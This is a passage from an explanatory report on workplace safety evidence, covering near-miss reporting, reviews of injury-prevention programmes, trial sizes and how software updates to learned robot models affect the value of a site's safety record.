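Unlike an injury count, a rating of potential severity can be argued down. A supervisor who doesn't want to stop a line for a day can say that nobody would have been standing there. Two people can reduce this problem by rating the event separately and writing down the worst realistic outcome before they discuss it. If the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel alleges, it dented a door and injured nobody, but it should rank at the top of any list ordered by potential severity, because an employee's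 head could have been where the door was.

Counts are still useful for following one kind of event at one place, such as stops at a crossing. They are much harder to interpret when they depend on people's willingness to report, because the number in the log is then the number of real events multiplied by the share reported. If a site has 40 near misses in January and workers report 10% of them, the log contains four. If repairs cut near misses to 20 in June but a better reporting system raises the share reported to 50%, the log contains ten, an increase of 150% even though near misses have halved.

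A manager can check whether reporting or the number of close calls has changed by looking at evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. If near-miss reports rise while hard braking, repair bills for collision damage and first-aid visits stay level or fall, people are probably reporting more. The manager can also compare the reports with camera recordings. In the capture–recapture example, workers had reported 20% of the near misses that the cameras recorded. If that share rises to 50%, the site should expect its count of reports to go up. If the share stays at 20% and the count still doubles, the robots or the people near them are probably having more close calls. A sudden drop in reports in the month when a manager introduces an injury-free bonus shouldn't be taken as evidence that the site is safer, because the bonus gives people a reason not to report.

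## Do logs, reviews and reporting rules reduce injuries?

Logging and ranking every event correctly protects nobody unless the site also fixes the hazards, such as badly placed pallets. Logs, reviews and reporting rules work if fewer people get hurt where employers use them. Researchers have looked at versions of this question on building sites and railroads, in a hospital, in an electrical factory and across more than 1,600 firms in Ontario. None of these studies tested the practices around robots, so some of the results should carry over and others may not.

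### Two reviews of workplace safety measures

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review published by the Campbell Collaboration, provides the broadest evidence. It covers 100 studies of 120 safety measures, with searches up to July 2015. Sixteen studies were randomised trials, 30 compared workplaces that made a change with workplaces that did not, and 54 followed injury figures over time. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality and a quarter as moderate.

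Engineering changes reduced injuries more than other measures, especially when nobody at the workplace had to decide to use them. A scanner that stops a cart automatically works this way, whereas an emergency stop button depends on someone pressing it. Programmes that combined several measures had moderate to strong effects, particularly if they included engineering changes. Attempts to improve the safety climate, meaning the crew's shared sense of how much priority safety gets, had modest effects over short follow-up periods. Training did little by itself, although Dyreborg and colleagues caution that it still matters alongside other measures. Intensive group discussions had a strong effect in the medium term, but the evidence is limited.

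The finding on engineering controls probably applies to robots better than the other findings in this section. More than half of the robot-related claims in Ohio involved contact with objects or equipment, and guards and scanners address this by keeping people and moving machines apart. But the finding is an average over many kinds of equipment, most of it simpler than a robot. An AI system that detects people is also an engineering control, and if it misses one person in fifty, it could easily prevent fewer injuries than a well-run meeting.

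Logs and meetings may also contribute to the benefits that the review credits to engineering. In the earlier warehouse example, the site put up the rail only because of its log and weekly review, but a study of the rail would count as evidence for engineering. The review is still evidence against meetings that produce only more instructions.

The evidence from construction is much weaker. Cochrane's *Interventions to reduce injuries in construction workers*, with searches up to April 2017, includes 17 studies, and the reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality for every comparison. A safety campaign inside one company reduced injuries both at first and over time, but a campaign across a region did not. Two studies of training and one of occupational health services, which included risk assessments, found no significant reduction.

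The Cochrane review reports that companies that received a subsidy for safer scaffolding started with 3.9 times as many injuries from falls as companies without one, and ended at about the same level. The safer scaffolding may well have helped, but a company with an unusually bad record tends to improve anyway, because part of the bad record was bad luck. This effect, called regression to the mean, can easily make such studies misleading. The same thing should happen at robot sites, since managers often start a weekly review just after a bad month, and the next month will probably look better whether or not the review did anything.

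The Cochrane reviewers concluded that nobody has adequately evaluated the vast majority of measures that safety textbooks, consultants and courses recommend. These measures may still reduce injuries.

### What toolbox talks change

Kearney and colleagues reviewed 14 American studies of toolbox talks, all of which reported positive results. Eleven measured workers' knowledge, 11 their attitudes and eight their behaviour. Only two measured health outcomes, and the reviewers describe those results as lower exposure to hazards and better protective behaviour, not as fewer injuries. Twelve of the studies were quasi-experiments, in which researchers did not assign people at random, and the reviewers did not formally assess the quality of any of the 14.

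All 14 results are positive, which is a little suspicious. Journals are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect, and a study with several outcomes can count as positive even if only one improves.

A trial with construction workers in Cincinnati illustrates the second problem. For *Evaluation of toolbox safety training in construction*, Eggerth, Keller and colleagues wrote eight talks on hazards such as ladders and power lines, each in two versions. Both versions had the same safety advice, but one also had a short story about a real accident and questions about how to prevent a similar one on the listeners' own site. The researchers randomly assigned nine companies to one version or the other. Supervisors gave one talk a week, and the workers took an eight-question quiz before the first talk and after the last.

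The average score across both groups rose from 6.97 to 7.46, and the workers who heard the stories scored slightly higher than the rest at the end. Ratings of the safety climate stayed the same. The researchers did not measure injuries.

The size of the benefit from the stories is unclear because the published figures are inconsistent. The final averages, 7.73 with stories and 7.34 without, differ by 0.39 of a question. Given the spread of scores in the two groups, that difference should give a test statistic of about 3.5, but Eggerth and colleagues report 1.69. An average of 7.53 in the story group would match the reported statistic, so the real gap was probably about 0.2 of a question. The result reached significance (p = 0.046) only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.09. On a separate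 scale for the impact of the training, the printed averages favour the talks without stories, although Eggerth and colleagues describe the result as favouring the stories.

The design has bigger problems. Only two companies heard the stories, so any difference between the groups could be due to the companies rather than the stories. 41% of the workers who took the first quiz did not take the second.

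The stories helped workers with five years' experience or less but made no clear difference to those with 11 years or more. This matters for robot users because almost everyone is a beginner with a new kind of robot, including people who have worked in warehouses for decades. The builders also knew most of the answers before the first talk, which left little room for improvement. A crew that has never worked beside a humanoid may have much more to learn, but better quiz scores would not show that injuries had fallen.

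Getting supervisors to hold the talks is a separate problem. In *Does sending Safety Toolbox Talks by text message to Residential Construction Supervisors*, Rice, Rimby and colleagues (2022) sent 56 supervisors in Oregon a link to a scripted talk every two weeks for three months. State rules require a safety meeting at least once a month and at the start of any job that lasts more than a week. Compliance improved by about 19%, but the supervisors' ratings of safety communication and of their crews' safety did not change significantly, so the study gives no evidence of safer work. It gives some evidence of more meetings, but it had no comparison group, and supervisors who knew that researchers would ask about their meetings may have held more of them or remembered more.

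Making the talks easier to prepare seems possible. Olson, Varga and colleagues (2016), in *Toolbox talks to prevent construction fatalities*, gave supervisors of eight crews a short script based on a fatal accident and, at another time, the full investigation report. The script saved them 15 minutes. In a separate test, 30 workers could correctly identify a hazard from over 1.5 metres further away in a line drawing than in a photograph. A site could use line drawings on its signs, for example to show a cart scanner's blind spots.

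Olson and colleagues cite earlier research that found a weak link between safety meetings and injuries. In a study of 28 construction sites, those where all the contractors took part in safety meetings tended to have lower injury rates, but the correlation was −0.27, which accounts for only about 7% of the differences in injury rates. Sites that get every contractor to a meeting are probably also better at organising other things, such as scaffolding and deliveries, which could also explain their lower injury rates.

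Coaching supervisors may be a better use of time than rewriting the talks. Olson and colleagues describe an experiment at four worksites outside construction, in which supervisors set goals for how often they discussed safety with their workers and received feedback for three months. The supervisors talked about safety more often, and safe working practices increased. Other researchers repeated this with construction foremen. Olson and colleagues report that only one of the two groups improved significantly, while Kearney and colleagues report gains in both. The construction study is one of the few that looked at whether crews worked more safely, and a supervisor of robot operators could copy the method at little cost.

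### Near-miss schemes on the railroads

The most detailed evaluation of near-miss reporting comes from American railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) sponsors a confidential scheme based partly on the one for pilots. NASA currently handles the reports for both schemes, and railroads agree not to discipline workers for certain mistakes they report. A team of workers, managers and FRA inspectors then looks for causes and recommends fixes.

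*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) covers about five years at each of the first four sites, two on freight railroads and two on passenger railroads.

| Site | Change in derailments | Compared with | Also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% fewer due to human factors | Another site, where they did not change significantly | Costs of human-factors incidents fell 53% (not significant) |
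| 2 | 30% fewer due to damaged switches | The same site when it used the scheme little or not at all | Injuries fell 18% |
| 3 | 20% fewer in the yard (not significant) | The same site before the scheme | Discipline hearings fell 39% |
| 4 | 32% fewer | Areas outside the scheme, where they fell 40% | Over three times as many reports per eligible worker as at any other site |

At Site 4, derailments fell by a third after the scheme began, but they fell even faster in areas without it. Without those areas for comparison, the drop would have looked like an effect of the scheme.

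Site 4 also gives managers a reason to be wary of setting targets for the number of reports. It had by far the highest reporting rate but no measurable safety benefit. Ranney and colleagues think that some workers there cared more about protection from discipline than about giving enough detail to prevent a repeat. The site also carried out few corrective actions, and its local union did not take part in them. A robot site that logged many incidents but made few repairs would have much the same problem.

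The 18% fall in injuries at Site 2 is the only direct evidence in this evaluation that the scheme prevented injuries. Injuries averaged 9.3 a month when the site made little or no use of the scheme and 7.6 when it used it heavily. But the site's own review team helped the evaluators decide which months counted as heavy use, by picking out the corrective actions that could have affected injuries. The four years before the scheme started all counted as low use, so any general improvement over the decade would also have made the scheme look effective. The evaluators also chose outcome measures separately for each site, which gave them more chances to find a success.

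The fall in derailments at Site 2 is easier to believe because it has a plausible explanation. A train that runs through a wrongly set switch can damage it. Crews used to try to fix the switch themselves to stay out of trouble, sometimes badly, and the next train would derail. Once they could report the damage without punishment, managers had the switch repaired at once, with no need to analyze trends. The same thing could happen with a robot if a worker drives a pallet truck into a parked cart, knocks its scanner out of line and is afraid to tell anyone. Protection from discipline would help most with damage like this, which the next person cannot see.

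Later results are less encouraging. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) compared accident rates per million train miles for railroads inside and outside the scheme. Participating railroads sometimes had lower rates, but not consistently over time, and the comparison could not account for other differences between the railroads.

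What the railroads did with the reports may explain much of this. Multer and colleagues sorted 232 corrective actions by type:

| Type of corrective action | Share |
|---|---|
| Administrative or organisational, such as a changed procedure | 43.5% |
| Symbolic, such as a sign or marking | 27.2% |
| Engineering | 15.5% |
| Behavioural | 13.8% |

About one in five actions was a written communication, the most common type. So the scheme collected reports on real hazards but mostly responded with the kinds of measures that work least well in the Campbell review. Only one of the railroads formally tracked whether its actions had worked. A robot site can avoid both mistakes with fairly little effort by checking at each log review what share of last quarter's actions changed the machine or the floor, and whether the problem came back.

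Both freight railroads among the scheme's first four sites left it. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers a newer pilot at one of the largest railroads, but its purpose was to improve how the pilot ran, not to measure injuries.

### A near-miss log in a factory

An electrical manufacturing plant is more like most robot users' workplaces than a railroad is. *Near-miss reporting system as an occupational injury preventive intervention in manufacturing* (Lander, Eisen and colleagues, 2011) examines one such plant, which kept a database of near misses, minor injuries and injuries serious enough for the official OSHA log. The rate of OSHA-logged injuries fell by about 16% a year between 1999 and 2006 (confidence interval 3% to 27%), which would add up to a drop of about 70% over seven years.

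General progress in safety probably can't account for all of the fall in injuries at the plant Lander and colleagues studied. National rates fell by only about 3% a year, from 10.9 incidents per 200,000 working hours in 1972 to 2.8 in 2017, according to figures cited in *Reducing Employee Injury Rates with a Hospital-wide Employee Safety Program* (Fink, Merkeley and colleagues, 2021). But Lander and colleagues modelled the injury rate over time at one plant, with no second plant for comparison, so newer machines, a change in the work or more reluctance to record injuries could have produced the same trend.

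The plant's log was also probably far from complete. It contained 261 near misses and 1,205 minor injuries. Near misses should be more common than injuries, because most accidents could easily have missed the person, so workers presumably reported only a small share of near misses. If the log helped, it may have been because people used it to follow up minor injuries.

### Wider safety programmes

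Employers usually introduce logs and meetings as part of a programme that also includes training, new equipment and more attention from managers. This makes it hard to say which part worked, but employers often have to decide on the programme as a whole.

The best recent study of such a programme is *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026). It covers a voluntary scheme that the workers' compensation board in Ontario, Canada, launched in November 2019. Firms choose from a list of safety topics, complete an action plan within a year and receive a rebate on their insurance premiums. The researchers matched 1,680 participating firms with similar firms that never joined, and compared how injury rates changed in the two groups over up to four years.

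Joining had no significant effect on lost-time injuries, meaning those that keep a worker off the job beyond the day of the injury. The pandemic complicated this result, since the figures included COVID-19 claims. Without those claims, injuries fell by 9% among firms that joined in the first few months and by 11% among those that joined over the following year, relative to the firms that stayed out. Results varied a lot by sector:

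- Manufacturing firms had 19% fewer lost-time injuries without COVID-19 claims, and 26% fewer by the fourth year.
- Construction firms showed no significant change.
- Healthcare firms showed no improvement, and in the fourth year their rate was 22% higher, which was just short of statistical significance.

Sivaraj and colleagues see stronger evidence of a benefit among firms that made progress in the programme. With COVID-19 claims included, completing an action plan made no clear difference. Without those claims, firms that completed at least one plan had 9% fewer lost-time injuries over the whole follow-up period and 14% fewer in the fourth year. But the 9% reduction is no larger than that among all the firms that joined, so it is weak evidence that completing a plan itself reduced injuries.

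Selection bias is a bigger worry. Firms that volunteer for a safety programme and complete part of it probably already have managers who care more about safety. Matching on size, industry and past claims removes only some of this bias. The programme may also have taught firms to handle claims differently. If an injured worker comes in the next day to do light duties, the injury no longer counts as lost time, so lost-time claims can fall even if injuries don't.

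The manufacturing result is the most relevant to robots because most industrial robots are in factories. Sivaraj and colleagues suggest that factories also have more stable working conditions, whereas a warehouse that changes its layout every month may be more like a building site. Firms that had already taken part in an earlier Ontario safety programme showed no clear benefit from the new one. A factory that already logs and reviews its robot incidents properly is therefore unlikely to gain much from adding a second system.

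Studies of other management systems have found a wide range of effects. For OHSAS 18001, a safety management standard, Sivaraj and colleagues list injury reductions of 1.5% in Spain, 15% in Denmark and 20 to 24% in the United States. The studies used different methods and counted different injuries, so the range reflects differences in the research as much as the effects of the standard.

Fink and colleagues describe a hospital programme that is closer to the combination of practices a robot site might use. From November 2017, a children's hospital in Washington, D.C. with about 7,000 employees put injury reports into a monthly dashboard, added employee safety to its daily check-in meeting and set up teams for five kinds of injury. The rate of injuries that led to days away from work, restricted work or a job transfer fell by 37%, from 1.48 to 0.93 per 200,000 hours worked.

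Results varied by type of injury. Between the 2017 and 2019 financial years, slips, trips and falls dropped by 37%, but injuries from needles and other sharp objects rose by a third, which could be chance, and overexertion injuries more than doubled from a low base. The hospital had no comparison group. Its initial rate was well above the national benchmark of 1.15, so regression to the mean may account for part of the decline. It also bought mechanical lifts, needleless devices and other equipment at the same time, and judging by the Campbell review, the equipment probably did more than the meetings. A hospital that uses delivery robots could copy the dashboard and the daily check-in, but should not expect a 37% reduction from those alone.

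### Regulation, inspections and publicity

Dyreborg and colleagues found that legislation helps to prevent accidents, but has smaller effects than engineering controls. Enforcement worked more consistently than legislation, but its effects were even smaller. Small effects can still matter because a law applies to every employer. A measure that prevents 3% of injuries among a million workers prevents more harm than one that prevents 30% at a single warehouse.

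In construction, the results of the nine studies of new regulations in the Cochrane review varied so much that their average is close to useless. Its confidence interval includes both a clear fall and a clear rise in injuries. The review includes only one study of inspections, and its result is even less certain. The review found no study of information campaigns used alone, and the Campbell review found the evidence on safety campaigns insufficient.

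The regulations in the Cochrane review set safety requirements for building sites, which is different from requiring companies to report incidents to an authority. A reporting rule should take longer to have an effect than a rule requiring guardrails, and the effect should be harder to trace, because someone has to read the reports and change something before anyone is protected. A reporting rule also tends to raise the number of recorded injuries, just as better reporting raises a site's count of near misses, so a fair evaluation would need figures collected independently of the rule, such as hospital admissions.

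### How large a robot trial would have to be

The obvious way to answer these questions is to assign workplaces at random and count injuries. Zwerling, Daltroy and colleagues found in *Design and Conduct of Occupational Injury Intervention Studies* that such trials are rare. One reason is that incidents are also rare, which makes it hard to detect an effect.

Suppose half of a group of sites start weekly log reviews and the other half carry on as before. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the amount of data they need is approximately:

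*site-years per group = 7.85 × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²*

Here *a* is the number of incidents per site-year without the reviews and *b* is the number with them. A site-year is one site observed for one year. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-distribution values for a 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power. The formula includes *a + b* because random variation in a count grows with the count.

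If the reviews cut incidents at each site from 2 a year to 1, a study would need about 24 site-years in each group to detect the change (7.85 × 3 ÷ 1). If they cut serious incidents from 0.1 a year to 0.05, it would need about 470 (7.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0025).

A meeting would be extraordinarily effective if it halved the number of incidents. Most of the injury reductions reported in this section were between 9% and 20%, so it makes sense to do the calculation for a 20% reduction as well.

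| Incidents per site-year without reviews | With reviews | Reduction | Site-years per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 24 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 20% | 177 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 50% | about 470 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 20% | about 3,530 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if every site had the same underlying risk. Real warehouses differ in layout, staff and robots, and this variation increases the number of sites needed. The railroad evaluation could detect an 18% change at a single site only because that site had about 860 injuries over the roughly eight years compared. A warehouse with two robot incidents a year would take more than 400 years to record as many.

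Counting near misses instead of injuries would allow a smaller trial. If a site has 40 near misses a year and the reviews cut them to 32, about nine site-years per group would be enough. But reviews also encourage people to report near misses, so it would be better to count something the robots record automatically, such as hard braking near a person. Hard braking is only a substitute for injuries, but both groups would measure it in the same way.

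A large company could run a useful trial without denying the reviews to any site. If it plans to introduce weekly reviews at all 60 of its warehouses, it can randomly choose 30 to start this year and have the rest start next year. That gives 30 site-years per group, enough to detect a halving of ordinary incidents if the sites are fairly similar. The company should choose the outcome before the trial starts, and count injuries from first-aid and medical records so that the reviews don't change what gets recorded. Detecting a 20% reduction in ordinary incidents would take about six companies of that size, and detecting the same reduction in serious injuries would take well over a hundred.

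## Does a safety record still count after the robot's software changes?

An injury record takes years to build up, and a robot's software can change several times in that time. If a cart has run for a year without hurting anyone and the maker then installs a new model, the site's managers have to decide how much of that year still counts as evidence of safety.

### How an update changes a robot's behaviour

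It is fairly easy to decide whether a safety record still counts for a fixed-program arm. If a technician changes one motion in its program, an engineer can list what changed and test it. The record for the other motions stays relevant until parts wear or someone alters the cell.

Nobody can make such a list for a learned model, because retraining it for one task can change how it performs others. Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, showed this with a simulated robot that succeeded in 59.8% of its attempts at ten tasks. When they retrained the model only on corrections for five tasks it did badly, overall success fell to 28.4%, and the robot almost always failed even those five tasks. When they mixed in the original training data, success rose to 72.4%.

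Real robot arms showed the same effect. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five tasks, and these models averaged 86.9 points out of 100. A single model that learned the five tasks one after another averaged 31.4 and scored zero on the second task. Mixing examples from earlier tasks into its training raised the average to 97.2. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) had reached a more optimistic conclusion, but Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests like the ones it used are too uniform to reveal the problem.

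These experiments measured task success, not safety, and no maker would knowingly release a model that had lost half its skills. A smaller change is more worrying because it could get through testing. For example, a cart might deliver more bins per hour after an update but pass closer to people at one corner.

A good model can also be wrong for a particular robot. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot in a fleet that handles vials gets the new model but still interprets its commands by the old convention, so a useful correction can become an unintended movement. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure rate by the robot and its surroundings together, so moving an unchanged robot to a busier warehouse can also make its record out of date.

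### Waymo's school-bus fix

The best public records of fleet updates come from driverless cars, because American manufacturers have to report safety defects to NHTSA. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

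The recall covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. The starting date suggests, but doesn't prove, that an update introduced the fault. Waymo said its updates by 17 November had "meaningfully improved performance", as Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*.

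The violations continued after the fix. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, is examining two incidents from January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to review in November 2026 whether the fix was adequate, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said that every affected car had it. The rate of violations may still have fallen, since about a year had passed since the fix, compared with under three months between the August release and the November one. But a site that had closed the case in November 2025 would have been wrong, because the fix did not end the problem.

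Austin's school district, an outside party, provided some of the evidence by documenting 19 violations. Warehouse packers could provide similar evidence by reporting what the carts do after an update.

According to NHTSA, in two other recalls Waymo limited where its cars could drive before it had a full software fix. In one, after finding that cars might enter standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits and updated the maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. In the other, it restricted freeway driving after problems at construction zones until it could find and address the causes. A warehouse can do this more easily than a taxi company, by closing an aisle to carts or lowering the speed limit.

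### Fresh evidence, or a record that carries over?

One position is that every update creates a new machine, which needs fresh evidence. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), which covers engineered systems in general, supports this. It argues that old data often represent a changed system poorly, and that uncertainty about the effect of the change often outweighs what the old data can contribute. A long record can even make an estimate less accurate, because the more old data an analyst includes, the more slowly the estimate moves towards the new failure rate.

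On the other view, the record carries over if the safety-rated layer and the operating limits stay the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that a simple monitor that brings a vehicle to a safe stop may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. If a cart's scanner, brakes and speed limit are unchanged, a new route planner doesn't change how quickly the cart stops.

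This is a good argument for keeping the evidence about the safety layer, but it doesn't justify keeping the whole injury record. The number of injuries also depends on how often the AI relies on the layer to prevent one:

*injury rate = rate of dangerous plans × share that the safety layer fails to stop*

In an invented example, the old model plans 10 dangerous movements per 1,000 robot-hours, and the safety layer fails to stop one in 10,000 of them. That gives one injury per million robot-hours. If the new model plans 50 dangerous movements per 1,000 robot-hours, the rate rises to five per million, even though the safety layer hasn't changed. The layer may also not cover some hazards, such as a gripper dropping a box on someone's foot.

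Engineers sometimes accept long service as evidence of safety, which they call a proven-in-use argument. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a recommendation for the two highest safety levels: a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed records of even minor changes. A site whose robots run for 80,000 hours a year would need more than 12 years to reach a million hours, and few learned models will stay unchanged for that long. A safety scanner sold to thousands of sites could qualify much sooner.

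In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the old record partial credit. In their example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer conditions, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under their assumptions, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 in summer, and adding more winter driving eventually makes almost no difference. They leave software updates to future work. The old record might deserve less credit after an update than after a change of season, because it is harder to be 90% confident that a retrained model is no worse.

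Keeping a robot's old record after an accident is more cautious than starting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright on software that fails a test and is then fixed. They found that keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assuming the fix changed nothing, is more conservative than discarding the record. After an update, a site should therefore give less weight to its earlier incident-free months but keep its old incidents on file, including those the update was meant to fix.

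### What a year without incidents shows

Even without an update, a clean record shows less than most people expect. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *n* robot-hours is:

*chance of no incidents = e^(−rate × n)*

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would make such a clean record even less likely. Solving for the rate gives:

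*upper bound = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Twenty robots that run 16 hours a day for 250 days a year accumulate 80,000 robot-hours. If they cause no incidents, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 80,000, or 7.5 incidents per 200,000 robot-hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't rule out a rate as high as 7.5. A fleet that averages one incident a year still has a 37% chance of having none in a given year.

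The bound gets much worse if each model version has to build its own record.

| Record without incidents | Robot-hours | Upper bound per 200,000 robot-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One site, three months on one version | 20,000 | 30 |
| One site, one year | 80,000 | 7.5 |
| One site, seven and a half years | 600,000 | 1 |
| 30 similar sites, three months on one version | 600,000 | 1 |

When a maker updates its robots every quarter, a single site doesn't have time between updates to learn much from its own clean record. Thirty sites that share their records could learn in three months what one site would need more than seven years to learn, which is another argument for a shared log.

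The calculation depends on three assumptions, and workplaces often break them.

- **Constant conditions.** The model, tasks, layout and people nearby stay the same. If the carts spent most of the year in empty aisles and now work beside packers, most of the 80,000 hours say little about the new job.
- **Independent events.** One incident doesn't make another more likely. Robots with the same model share its weaknesses, so a new kind of shiny packaging could cause trouble for all 20 on the same day.
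- **Complete reporting.** The log includes every incident. If staff record only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 15.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also lists limited use, cautious operators and chance as reasons why a record may show no harm. Managers can easily mistake the effect of people's caution for evidence that the robot is safe. If workers keep well away from a new humanoid for its first six months, its record will look excellent until they get used to the robot.

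### Proposals for safer updates

Researchers have proposed several ways to manage updates, mostly adapted from ordinary software. Few of the proposals come with evidence from working fleets.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 real robots that pool their experience to improve a shared model, which all of them then use. The updated models succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of attempts at five tasks, with 120 trials per task. These figures measure task success, not safety. Even if none of a task's 120 trials included a dangerous movement, by the same arithmetic the true rate could still be as high as one in every 40 trials.

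**Recording versions.** Besides the version fields in the incident log, *Physical AI* proposes a list for each release that covers the model, its command units, controller settings, motor firmware and supported hardware. It also proposes a separate calibration record for each robot. *RoboLineage* (2026) would add a record of the release decision, including the evidence, remaining risks, approvals and the version to go back to. A person still has to confirm each release. EU law will require some software records, but not a record of the reasons for releasing an update.

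**Replaying near misses.** *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends regression tests after minor changes, to check that what worked before still works. A site's log of near misses is a good source of these tests. The simplest method is to feed the recorded sensor data to the new model and see what it would have done. But once the new model steers differently, the old camera images no longer match what the robot would see, so engineers have to continue the test in simulation or with a dummy on the real floor. A robot that passes 20 times in a row could still fail about one time in seven. The tests also need to include ordinary tasks, because Karli and Fitzgerald's robot got worse at tasks that nobody had tried to change.

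A new version can be released to a few robots first, which software companies call a canary release. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that this is standard for ordinary software but little studied for learned models whose surroundings are changing. If a warehouse gets busier during the trial, comparing this month's robots with last month's will mislead. *Physical AI* therefore recommends running the old and new versions side by side. It also warns that a better average across the fleet can hide a problem with one type of gripper.

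A small trial can't show that injuries are rare, but it can detect changes in common events. Two carts running 16 hours a day for 10 working days produce only 320 robot-hours, and even with no incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate is 1,875 per 200,000 robot-hours. If carts on the old version make 10 protective stops per 100 robot-hours, the trial carts should make about 32, so 64 would be a clear warning.

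The release can then expand as evidence accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use past failure-free operation, such as flight tests, to predict the chance of completing a limited amount of further operation without failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer work that links such predictions to the stages of a driverless-car release to limit early risk. Work on workplace robots is less advanced. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) tested its canary system only on a simulated arm, and *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes upgrade checks modelled on software practice.

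If a new version performs worse, the site rolls back to the old one. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested this by planting three bad updates in each of four runs. The system restored the previous version whenever performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. It caught all three updates in three of the runs and none in the fourth, where the drops were too small to trigger it. The paper concluded that updates should be tested before release, with rollback as a backup, because rollback works only after the robot has used the bad version. Rollback also can't undo harm that has already happened, such as a spilled sample or a broken foot. *Physical AI* recommends checking the calibration and running a physical test before a restored robot returns to work.

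**Revising the safety case.** A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that the safety case name the exact versions, tasks, tools and operating area, and the changes that would require new tests. After an update or incident, only the claims it affects need to be reviewed again. The table shows how this might work for a warehouse cart.

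| Claim | Evidence | After a new route-planning model | After a near miss with a crouching worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cart stops within half a metre once it brakes | Brake tests at full load | Keep, if the speed and load limits are the same | Keep, unless the recording shows slow braking |
| The scanner detects people in the cart's path | Tests with standing and crouching dummies | Keep, if the safety settings are the same | Reopen, and repeat the crouching test |
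| The cart slows down at blind corners | Speeds from the log | Test again | Check the cart's speed in the recording |
| The cart rarely needs a protective stop | Stops per 100 robot-hours | Start a new count beside the old one | Look for similar stops at the same place |

This settles much of the disagreement about updates, because the brake tests can still count while the evidence about route planning has to be collected again. It works only if the employer knows what the update changed. If the maker describes an update as "performance improvements", the employer has no basis for relying on any of the old evidence. The purchase contract should therefore require the maker to provide a list of changes and test results before each update, and give the employer the right to refuse or delay it.
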